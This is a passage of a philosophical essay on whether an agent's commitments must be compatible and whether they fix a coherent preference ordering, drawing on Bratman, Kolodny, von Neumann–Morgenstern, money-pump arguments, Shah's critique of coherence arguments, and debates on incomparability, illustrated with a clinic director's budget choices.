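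The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a related case the same way. A man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he won't do, but he thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bicycle. Can he still rationally intend to arrive on time? Perhaps it is better to say that he aims to arrive on time but doesn't intend to.

The argument from unity therefore can't cover everything people call a goal. Most people would say that the player has two goals, hitting target 1 and hitting target 2. If so, a rational person can have goals that she knows are incompatible. The argument holds only for ends in the stricter sense of what an agent is committed to achieving. In that sense, the player has a single end, hitting one target or the other, so there is no incompatibility.

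### Conflicts that nobody has noticed

The director has promised to give a speech at her deputy's leaving lunch on the 14th. She also intends to attend a scanner demonstration in another city at noon on the second Tuesday of the month, which is the 14th. She knows how the dates fall that month but hasn't noticed that the two plans conflict.

Unlike the man with the petrol, the director has no false beliefs. Her beliefs together imply that she can't do both things, but she hasn't checked whether she can. Her intentions are therefore not strongly consistent by Bratman's definition, and her ends are incompatible given what she believes.

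Some conflicts are also much harder to find than this one. Three purchases of $40,000 each would exceed a budget of $100,000, although any two would fit. Comparing commitments in pairs is therefore not enough. A person with a thousand commitments has 499,500 pairs to check and more than 166 million groups of three.

The claim that the system excludes incompatible commitments is therefore plausible only as a claim about responsibility, as in Brandom's account of unity. The director is answerable for the double booking even before her deputy mentions the date, and once she is reminded, she has to apologise or rearrange something. This supports only the weaker conclusion that a unified agent's ends are required to be compatible, even though at any given time they may not be.

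### Consistent rules that conflict in practice

So far the director could always restore consistency by changing her mind. Norms and promises are more stubborn.

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas are real but don't show that anyone's principles are inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances (quoted in McConnell, 1988, *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*). Suppose a professor ought to keep an appointment with a student and ought to help the victim of an accident. If the accident happens on the way to the appointment, he can't do both, but the two rules are still consistent because there could be a world in which nobody has an accident at an inconvenient time.

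McConnell doubts that this is much comfort to the person in the dilemma. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep her client's confidences and a duty to tell the court if the client lies under oath. In a world where clients never lied, she could fulfil both duties, but she can't once her client has lied.

Marcus's test for rules is close to Bratman's weak consistency, since both require only that there be *some* possible way for things to go that would satisfy everything. Compatible ends need strong consistency, which means it must be possible to achieve them all in the world as the agent believes it to be. The lawyer's duties are weakly consistent but not strongly consistent. Revising the rules may not remove a conflict, because a single rule can produce one. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if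 she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that both of her obligations come from the same precept, so the conflict isn't between two rules.

Whether such a person has incompatible commitments depends on a dispute in the logic of obligation. McConnell explains that anyone who accepts dilemmas must reject one of two principles. One is that a person can do whatever she ought to do. The other is that if she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both A and B. If both principles hold and the lawyer has both duties, it follows that she can fulfill both, which contradicts the assumption that she can't. Opponents of dilemmas keep both principles and say that one of her duties lapses. Defenders can reject the second principle and say that she ought to fulfill each duty, but deny that she ought to fulfill both together.

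Unlike duties, intentions have to be compatible, because people use them to plan what to do. The lawyer can have two conflicting duties, but if she intended both to speak and to stay silent, she would have no plan for the hearing. She has to settle on one, and if dilemmas are real, she remains bound by the other duty and may owe somebody an apology or compensation afterwards. So if an agent's practical commitments include every norm she accepts and every promise she has made, unity can't guarantee that she can fulfil them all, but it can still require that what she has settled on doing be possible.

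A person's commitments can also be consistent with each other but conflict with other people's plans. In another of McConnell's examples, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a particular doll, and the only shop in town has one left. Neither parent has conflicting commitments, yet they can't both keep their promises.

### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Niko Kolodny has challenged the assumption that people have a reason to be coherent *as such*. Reasons for an intention concern what would be good about acting on it, and reasons for a belief concern whether it is true. A separate reason to make attitudes fit together would have to be of a third kind, and it is hard to say what kind. Caring about fit for its own sake can look like a fetish for what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness". Coherent people generally do better, which might be a reason to become the sort of person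 who is usually coherent, but it wouldn't follow that there is a reason to be coherent on each occasion. Someone can also become coherent by giving up the wrong attitude.

Kolodny also explains why incoherence seems wrong even if there is no such reason. A person who is told that her attitudes conflict feels pressure to change because she already thinks, or would think on reflection, that she has reason to change one of them in particular.

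This explanation fits many cases, but not one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman intends to kill her boss, though she knows she should give up that intention. She believes she can succeed only by poisoning the office coffee, so she makes her attitudes coherent by forming the intention to poison it. She has gone against her own view of her reasons, yet she seems to have satisfied *some* requirement. The clinic is a milder case. If the director intended to spend this year's money on both the nurse and the scanner, she would have to give up one intention, though she doesn't regard either as a mistake.

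Kolodny's supporters reply that the clinic director has an ordinary reason not to have both intentions, because one is bound to fail and the director will waste a deposit or some weeks of work on it. Jonathan Way makes a similar point about intending an end without intending the means, since the person wastes attention on a project that will not succeed. This waste is real, but the amount varies and is sometimes close to zero.

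Bratman replies that people have a reason to govern their own lives. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argues that this reason normally favours coherence in the particular case. To govern herself in spending the budget, the director must have a position on how to spend it. If she intends both purchases while believing that she can afford only one, there is no fact about what her position is. The incoherence is itself a failure of self-government, even if it does little harm.

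This is the best of the replies because it identifies something wrong with the conflict itself. It is less persuasive about the poisoner, whose self-government is not obviously worth having on that occasion, though Bratman's "normally" may exclude her. It also relies on a value close to unity, so it may not persuade someone who sees no point in being unified. But the argument about ends begins with an agent who already has a unified system and is answerable for keeping it consistent. If Kolodny is right, she may have no special reason to be that kind of agent, but such an agent would still have to remove conflicts among her ends.

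### Choosing an end without approving of it

The argument also assumes that people act from the commitments they answer for. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, imagines a man who resolves, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He doesn't think this is best, and may not think it good in any way. Yet the resolution is his, and if he forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed to do what he set out to do.

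Wallace is arguing against Christine Korsgaard, who holds that choosing an end means accepting a principle that makes it worth pursuing. She argues that to stick to an end despite distraction and weakness, a person must be able to tell himself why he is pursuing it. Wallace replies that the book-burner can tell himself that he has resolved to pursue his end, without having to regard that as a justification.

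Wallace thinks the norm of means-end coherence still applies to such people. A man decides at midnight, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum. The first shop is closed and the second has run out, so he tracks down the one place in town that can sell him a bottle. Wallace calls this *cleverness*, a kind of rationality. If the man remained determined to have the rum but refused to go there, he would be making a familiar mistake. So the pressure to make intentions fit together comes from being committed to an end, whether or not one approves of it. Wallace accepts the wide-scope norm because it doesn't imply that the man has any reason to go to the shop.

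Wallace's explanation of the norm, however, doesn't cover incompatible ends. He argues that nobody can intend something without believing it possible. So someone has incoherent beliefs if she intends an end while knowing that it depends on her intending certain means and that she doesn't intend those means. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who intends both to go to tonight's game and not to go need only believe that each is possible, and those beliefs are consistent. Bratman's explanation works better here because no plan for the evening could include both.

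The rum buyer is still a problem for the argument from unity. If he accepts a norm of staying sober on work nights, his practical commitments conflict, he knows it, and he acts on the one he thinks worse. His action comes from an intention but not from his considered outlook.

Defenders of Korsgaard can respond that he is committed to the rum only because he sees something good in it. Esterhazy (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, defends a view of this type, on which practical commitments are by nature governed by rules and people who act intentionally always act with some good in view. Wallace answers that an angry or tempted person may have the *thought* that an act would be good without believing it, just as one can have the thought that a charming fraud is a friend while knowing better. This seems right for outbursts and late-night errands.

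It is less convincing for ends that last. Wallace concedes that a person can't easily plan around an intention she thinks mistaken. If she believes she ought to spend next Saturday at the office, it would be odd for her to say she intends to stay at home and watch the game, because she would be hoping not to carry out her own plan. People usually endorse the ends they organise years of their lives around, and those are mostly the ends in question when people ask whether an agent's goals are coherent.

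### The argument that survives

A defensible version of the argument has to make narrower claims:

1. A unified agent is answerable for all its commitments together, and for the most part it acts on them.
2. It must not keep intentions that it can see, by reasoning from its own beliefs, to be impossible to carry out together. When it finds such a conflict, it usually removes it.
3. The ends that it has settled on achieving are intentions.
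4. Therefore, the ends that it has settled on must be compatible by its own lights, and for the most part they are.

The conclusion doesn't cover targets that the agent is only trying to reach or duties that it can't cancel. It also allows for accidental double bookings and occasional lapses, such as a bottle of rum. But it does imply that a clinic director can't remain unified while knowingly planning to spend the same money on both a nurse and a scanner.

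If she expects to have the money in both years, she can plan to make the two purchases in either order. Both plans are consistent with her beliefs and her promise, and the demand for compatible ends does not favor either one.

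## What expected utility theory requires of preferences

The director would have to compare her two plans to choose between them on their merits. Decision theory begins with such comparisons. Its central result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, gives the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them.

### From money to utility

Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the practice of averaging over outcomes to Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout. This rule is implausible for a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite. Under Pascal's rule, people should therefore give up any sum they have for a ticket, but hardly anybody would.

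In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer replied that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have. Bernoulli measured the satisfaction a person gets from wealth by the logarithm of that wealth. By this measure, the endless lottery is worth as much as a certain $2 to someone with no other money.

Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function, and it covered only money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from one person's preferences over outcomes of any kind and derived that person's utilities from them.

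### The four axioms

A lottery, in this theory, is any option whose outcomes have known probabilities, including an option with only one possible outcome. Write A ≽ B if a person likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if she prefers A, and A ~ B if she is indifferent. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)B for a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The axioms are:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A director who prefers the nurse to the scanner satisfies this for that pair. The director with a preferential gap between them does not.
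- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A director who likes the nurse at least as much as the scanner, and the scanner at least as much as a new boiler, must like the nurse at least as much as the boiler.
- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some *p* from 0 to 1 such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ~ B. If a director ranks the nurse above the scanner and the scanner above nothing, then some chance of getting the nurse, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to her as the scanner.
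- **Independence.** For any C and any *p* above 0, A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a burst pipe will use up the whole budget. A director who prefers the nurse to the scanner must also prefer "the nurse, unless the pipe bursts" to "the scanner, unless the pipe bursts".

Philosophers have disputed every one of these requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that a person must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will take one option or the other. But most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have made that judgement.

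Transitivity can seem to fail when different features stand out in different comparisons. A buyer choosing among three cars might compare the first and second by speed, the second and third by safety, and the first and third by beauty. The philosopher John Broome replies that once a car is fully described, how good it is can't depend on which car it is compared with.

People who say that they would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and crossing carries a small risk of death. Their behavior is therefore consistent with continuity, even though continuity looks wrong to them.

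The best-known objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and has to choose first between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is certain. Many also prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably win nothing either way and L3 has the larger prize. But tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so by independence they should not affect either preference. Without those tickets, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4. No utility function fits both preferences, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0),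 and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

Broome responds by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so it is worse than winning nothing when one would probably have won nothing anyway. Once these count as different outcomes, the preferences satisfy independence. This seems a fair description of how people feel, but the method is risky because anyone could defend any preferences by dividing outcomes finely enough.

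### Measuring a utility

Suppose a colleague who runs a similar clinic does rank her options. She prefers the nurse (N) to the scanner (S), and the scanner to spending nothing this year (Z). Only one suitable nurse has applied, and he may turn the job down when it is too late to buy anything else. She can buy the scanner now, or hold the money for him and risk ending up with nothing.

If she were 95 percent sure that he would accept, she would wait for him. At 40 percent she would buy the scanner. When she considers the chances in between, she finds that she is indifferent at 70 percent:

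S ~ 0.7N + 0.3Z

Let her utility be 1 for N and 0 for Z. Then the utility of the scanner is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Because the unit and zero point are arbitrary, the ratio of two utilities doesn't measure how much she wants one option relative to the other. On the original scale, the scanner's utility is 70 percent of the nurse's. If she multiplies each utility by 40 and adds 10, she gets 50 for the nurse, 38 for the scanner and 10 for nothing, and the ratio becomes 76 percent. The utilities also don't show whether one person wants something more than another person does. Another director might also be indifferent at 70 percent but be delighted with the nurse, while this one considers him the least bad option.

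The numbers are useful because they apply to choices she hasn't considered yet. Suppose the scanner's supplier is unreliable, and an order has a 90 percent chance of producing a scanner and a 10 percent chance of producing nothing. The nurse has a 60 percent chance of accepting. Ordering the scanner has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and waiting for the nurse has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If she satisfies the axioms, she will order the scanner.

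### The theorem and why it holds

Let there be finitely many outcomes, and let L(*x*) be the probability of outcome *x* in lottery L. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over all lotteries on these outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ M(*x*)*u*(*x*).

Each sum runs over all outcomes, so it is the expected utility of a lottery. Any other function that fits the same preferences has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0, as the colleague's second scale does.

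The proof generalizes what the colleague did for her scanner. It also assumes that she treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

1. Take the best outcome and the worst. If she is indifferent between them, she is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function will do. If not, independence implies that, in gambles between these two outcomes, she always prefers a higher chance of the best.
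2. By continuity, for each outcome *x* there is a gamble between the best and the worst that she likes exactly as much as *x*. There can be only one, since she prefers higher chances to lower ones. Let *u*(*x*) be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble.
3. Now take any lottery and replace each of its outcomes with the matching gamble. By independence, each replacement leaves her indifferent. The result is one large gamble between the best and the worst, and its chance of the best is Σ L(*x*)*u*(*x*), the expected utility of the original lottery.
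4. By transitivity, she must rank any two lotteries in the same order as the large gambles that match them, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The unreliable order illustrates the third step. She values a 90 percent chance of a scanner as much as a 90 percent chance of a 70 percent chance of the nurse, which is a 63 percent chance of the nurse.

The theorem takes probabilities as given, so it applies more easily to a roulette wheel than to a job application. Leonard Savage removed this limitation in 1954. In his theory, a person has preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, and if those preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine both her utilities and a unique set of probabilities. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over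 every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones, such as an act that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey avoided these by attaching both probability and desirability to propositions, so that the desirability of an act is the average desirability of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities given the act. But in Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person's preferences may not determine her beliefs. Two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and still differ even on which of two events is more likely.

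### A money pump

The theorem doesn't give anybody a reason to satisfy the axioms. For transitivity, the usual reason is that a person whose preferences run in a circle will pay to end up where she started. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets the story in 1955. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract:

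| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The academic preferred the new contract every time, and he now has his original contract and $60 less. The dean can start again.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid the cycle. He would foresee that if he traded C for B, he would then pay to return to A, so the second trade would lead him back to A with less money. He would therefore stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for C, which he prefers to A.

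Gustafsson's answer is a different scheme, which the dean can announce in advance. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for $20 and to make no further offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if he refuses that too, to exchange A for C. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that he would accept the last offer, since he prefers C to A. The offer of B is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So the first offer is a choice between keeping A for $20 and getting B. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

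This argument assumes that at each point he considers only the options still ahead of him. If he could resolve at the outset to refuse everything, and stick to it, he would keep his money, but Gustafsson argues that this kind of resoluteness has problems of its own. The argument works even if no one is likely to meet such a dean. On Gustafsson's view, preferences are irrational if they would force a person to pay without gaining anything in some possible situation, since whether he is rational shouldn't depend on which situations he happens to face.

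The money-pump argument works only against cyclic preferences. A person with a preferential gap can turn down any of the trades that would exploit her, so completeness needs a separate argument. Against violations of continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump.

### Representing preferences and having a utility function

Philosophers disagree about whether the scanner already had a utility of 0.7 for the colleague before anyone asked her, when she may never have thought about a 70 percent chance of a nurse. Some hold that utility is a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, and that her preferences reveal it. Others think it is only a convenient way to record her preferences, a view that Buchak calls formalism. Functionalists think that utility is real but that its role in preference is at least part of what makes it utility. The theorem is compatible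 with all of these views because it establishes only that some function fits her preferences.

Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. The narrow reading is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation". The wide reading requires that there be *some* utility function whose expectation the person maximises. Only the wide reading is equivalent to the axioms. A person can satisfy it by making her preferences conform to the axioms, without consulting any utilities, and two people with opposite preferences can both satisfy it. The narrow reading makes sense as advice only for someone who has a utility function independent of the preferences that the advice is supposed to guide.

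More than one utility function may fit the same person's behaviour. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Suppose one director thinks a power cut has a 50 percent chance of happening and would cost $4,000, while another thinks it has a 2 percent chance and would cost $100,000. Without a generator, each expects to lose $2,000, so each will pay up to $2,000 for one. An observer who saw only the purchases couldn't tell which director thinks a power cut is more likely and which thinks it would cost more.

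### Any behaviour maximises something

The gap between fitting a utility function and having a goal is wider than this. Rohin Shah's argument about it, which lies behind the twitching creature described earlier, uses a simple construction. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, supposes that we know an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history of the world. Let *h* be a history and *a* an action, and define

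*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises *U*. Suppose a director orders a scanner on Monday, cancels it on Tuesday and loses a $500 deposit, then orders it again on Wednesday. She scores 3 on *U* for those three days, and any other course of action would have scored at most 2.

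The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can seem empty as a result. Shah explains that most of the axioms concern lotteries, and someone who watches an agent act in a predictable world sees no lotteries. The only remaining requirement is a transitive ranking of histories, which an observer can satisfy by putting whatever happened at the top. The axioms constrain behaviour more if outcomes are states of the world at a given time. The academic then ends up with the contract he began with and $60 less, which is plainly worse for him. If outcomes are whole histories, he may have preferred the one that included that afternoon with the dean. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) gives a more ordinary example, in which a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and no one thinks the airline has money-pumped her.

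Shah's other examples include an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter "A", and one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Nobody could exploit them, because it is hard to find anything they want to keep. Even an intelligent agent could behave like this. Shah imagines one that predicts the world accurately but never uses its predictions when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Shah also allows that an agent that explicitly calculates with a utility function would probably pursue goals in the ordinary sense, since the function has to be fairly simple for the agent to store it.

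### Limits on what goals can be about

Even *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical response to Shah's argument, calls it "technically sound". One way to answer the argument is to restrict what utilities may depend on. If *U* cannot assign an action higher utility merely because the agent takes it, the director's three days with the scanner no longer count as a success.

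The right restriction is harder to state. Allowing utilities to depend only on the state of the world at a single time would exclude Shah's construction, but also much that people care about. For example, whether hiring a nurse keeps a promise depends on what the director said last year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an outcome can include the character of the act that led to it, such as its involving a lie, and an agent with practical commitments needs outcomes of this kind.

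Gustafsson proposes a different limit, which treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. This rules out the academic's defence that he was never pumped because "contract A when I could have kept it for free" is a different outcome from contract A. It still lets the director distinguish keeping a promise from breaking one, assuming that it is rational to care about the difference. But it relies on a prior judgement about what people may rationally care about, and the four axioms were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

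Other restrictions appeal to simplicity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to come from the second process than from the first. In a stricter version, the reward function gives almost no reward except in a few places, so a good policy has to look ahead. A policy of twitching would presumably score badly, because few such reward functions make twitching the best policy.

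One test of the idea used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, with optimal policies for half and random ones for the rest. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of policy apart to some extent, and the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. This approach treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which seems right, but a policy's score depends on which reward functions one considers likely beforehand, including any that reward only staying in place.

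Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but doesn't think this settles much. For Grace, coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs. Two couples sitting in parked cars can look the same from outside, even though one couple is enjoying their conversation and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple has a conflict to resolve and will probably drive off eventually.

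Grace applies this to an imaginary software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one that costs $7 and adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the assistant in fact wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these wants differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change.

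According to AI Impacts, an agent with inconsistent preferences will change them only if it can notice the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for it to matter, cares about the loss, and can alter its own preferences. How strongly agents are pushed towards consistency is unknown. Grace observes that people still have Allais's preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

This reply still assumes an agent that already has ordinary preferences. Grace also mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are odd but consistent, so they give it no reason to change them. Anyone who called its goals confused would have to say that the day of the week is not the sort of thing that should matter.

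So both replies to Shah rely on some view of what an agent's preferences are about. An agent has coherent goals in the most demanding sense only if a utility function fits her preferences and she could recognise the outcomes it ranks as things she cares about. Without the second condition, every agent would qualify, including the director who kept ordering and cancelling her scanner.

Anyone who knows an agent's unified commitments knows much about what her preferences should depend on. The clinic director's ends concern patients, promises and solvency, so a utility function that gave extra value to placing an order on a Wednesday would not describe any of them. But someone who knew her commitments would still not know how she would rank hiring a nurse against buying a scanner.

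## Whether commitments fix a preference ordering

Each of the director's commitments gives her a way to compare the nurse with the scanner. She can ask which lets her treat more patients, which keeps her promise sooner, and which leaves more money in the bank. She needs a rule to turn these three comparisons into one ranking. Her commitments don't supply one, but she could try several.

Suppose she is also considering a new boiler. It is the cheapest purchase, and the more money she has left at the end of the year, the sooner she can afford the nurse afterwards. The figures are invented:

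| Option | Extra patients treated per year | Months until the nurse starts | Cash at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (N) | 250 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Nurse, with waste (N-minus) | 250 | 1 | $39,500 |
| Scanner (S) | 400 | 24 | $55,000 |
| Boiler | 50 | 13 | $62,000 |

### Ranking options only where every commitment agrees

A cautious director might rank one option above another only if it is at least as good by every commitment and better by at least one. This ranking is transitive and never produces a cycle, because if X is at least as good as Y by every commitment, and Y is at least as good as Z by every commitment, then X is at least as good as Z by every commitment.

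The rule also leaves many pairs of options unranked. It ranks N above N-minus, because the two differ only in the wasted $500. But it doesn't rank the scanner against the nurse, because the scanner is better for patients and cash and worse for the promise. It doesn't rank the boiler against either of them. Adding commitments leaves more pairs unranked. If each commitment independently had an even chance of favouring either of two options, three commitments would all agree a quarter of the time, and ten would agree about once in 500.

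A gap differs from indifference because the wasted $500 would break a tie but does not close the gap. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. The director's rule gives the same result, since the scanner delays the nurse by 23 months whether or not she wastes the money.

Unlike indifference, gaps in preference are not transitive. The director, for example, has a gap between N and S and between S and N-minus, but not between N and N-minus.

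Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) asks how anyone could compare a career in accounting with one in skydiving, and concludes that two things can be "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Boot thinks the test supports incomparability instead, as Joseph Raz did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for pairs in which neither is better and they aren't equally good, and "incomparable" for pairs with no positive value relation. John Broome suspects that such cases involve vagueness, so that it may be neither true nor false that the scanner is better than N-minus. If so, one of the test's premises is indeterminate, and the test proves less than it seems to. The dispute matters little here, because on all three views the director's commitments don't determine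 which option she should choose.

She could still complete her ranking without contradicting any part of it. A theorem Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 implies that every transitive ranking with gaps can be extended to a complete ordering that keeps all its preferences. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, give the exact condition, which Suzumura had found in 1976. A set of preferences extends to at least one complete ordering if and only if no cycle in it contains a strict preference. This condition is a good formal counterpart of consistency.

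Unified commitments can fit more than one preference ordering. Leaving the boiler aside, the director can put the scanner above N, level with N, between N and N-minus, level with N-minus, or below N-minus. All five orderings respect her one firm preference, which is for N over N-minus. Her commitments exclude only orderings that put N-minus above N.

### Giving one commitment absolute priority

Another director might put solvency first. She ranks options by cash, uses patients to break ties, and uses the promise to break any ties that remain. Theorists call this ranking lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, then the second. It puts the boiler first, then the scanner, then N, then N-minus. It covers every pair of options without requiring her to decide how many patients a dollar is worth.

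The difficulty appears when she faces risk. Suppose that she first minimises the chance of insolvency and considers the number of patients only when two options carry exactly the same chance. Take three outcomes:

- The clinic is solvent and treats 400 extra patients.
- The clinic is solvent and treats no extra patients.
- The clinic is insolvent.

She prefers each outcome to the next one on the list. Continuity requires some probability *p* at which she would be indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and insolvency otherwise. No such *p* exists. She refuses the gamble at any *p* below 1, even at 0.999999, where the chance of insolvency is one in a million. If *p* is 1, she prefers the gamble because she gets the extra 400 patients at no risk. Her preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but no utility function can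 represent them.

Absolute priority is hard to follow in practice. Almost everything a clinic does slightly changes its chance of insolvency, so two options almost never carry exactly the same risk. A director who put avoiding insolvency absolutely first would turn away 400 patients to reduce the chance from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Many people who say that something comes first would be appalled by that, and probably mean only that it matters a great deal.

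The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences. Suppose she takes the option with more cash if the difference is above $10,000, and otherwise the one with more patients. She has three possible budgets:

| Budget | Cash | Extra patients |
|---|---|---|
| X | $20,000 | 600 |
| Y | $30,000 | 400 |
| Z | $40,000 | 200 |

X and Y are close enough in cash that she decides between them based on patients, so she prefers X. For the same reason, she prefers Y to Z. But X and Z differ by $20,000, which is enough for her to decide based on cash, so she prefers Z to X and her preferences form a cycle. Absolute priority gave her an ordering, but she lost it by making a concession to common sense. Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts one imperceptible increase in pain after another, has a similar problem.

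### Letting the majority of commitments decide

The director could instead give each commitment a vote. In the first table, the scanner beats the nurse two to one, on patients and cash. The nurse beats the boiler on patients and the promise, and the boiler beats the scanner on the promise and cash. So she prefers the scanner to the nurse, the nurse to the boiler, and the boiler to the scanner.

Each column is a transitive ranking of the options. The cycle comes from the rule that combines the columns, not from a miscount or any confusion about her commitments. The same thing happens in Condorcet's voting paradox, where three voters with transitive preferences produce a cyclic majority. If the three columns were random rankings of three options, a cycle would appear one time in 18.

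Kenneth May applied this reasoning to a single person's mind. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he reported experiments in which people had circular preferences, and offered a theory that predicts such preferences when they rest on numerous criteria. He concluded that in many economic situations no utility function could even approximate what people prefer.

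Majority rule can produce cycles that extend far beyond three options. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, as budgets do, majority cycles spread over the whole space of options except under very restrictive conditions. A chain of majority victories then leads from almost any option to almost any other. If commitments took the place of McKelvey's voters, a director could move from a sensible budget to a ruinous one with two of her three commitments favouring every step. These cycles disappear if the options lie along a single line and each commitment favours one point on it, with options getting steadily worse on either side. A choice of how many hours to open might meet this condition, but a choice among a nurse, a scanner and a boiler doesn't.

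It is less clear how often real people reason this way. In a famous 1969 study, Amos Tversky used gambles designed to detect people who ignored small differences, as the director with the $10,000 threshold did. Dana, Davis-Stober and their co-author re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is still lacking. People often choose differently when they face the same pair twice, so a circle of choices may be only noise. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He asked participants to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, who surely differ on many criteria. They fitted four models that require transitivity and four that don't, and all the transitive models explained the choices better. So people with several criteria may not usually count votes among them, though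 anyone who did could still end up with circular preferences.

Majority rule is flawed because it ignores the size of each difference. The scanner leaves the clinic with $15,000 more than the nurse does, and the nurse arrives 23 months sooner if the director hires him now, but the rule counts each of these as one vote. To take account of size, the director has to decide how much cash makes up for a month's delay, and she lacks that rate of exchange.

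### A norm about what else is on the table

All the rules so far compare two options by looking only at those two, but some norms also depend on what other options are available. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing. She takes nothing out of decency, but she would have taken an apple if the basket had held two.

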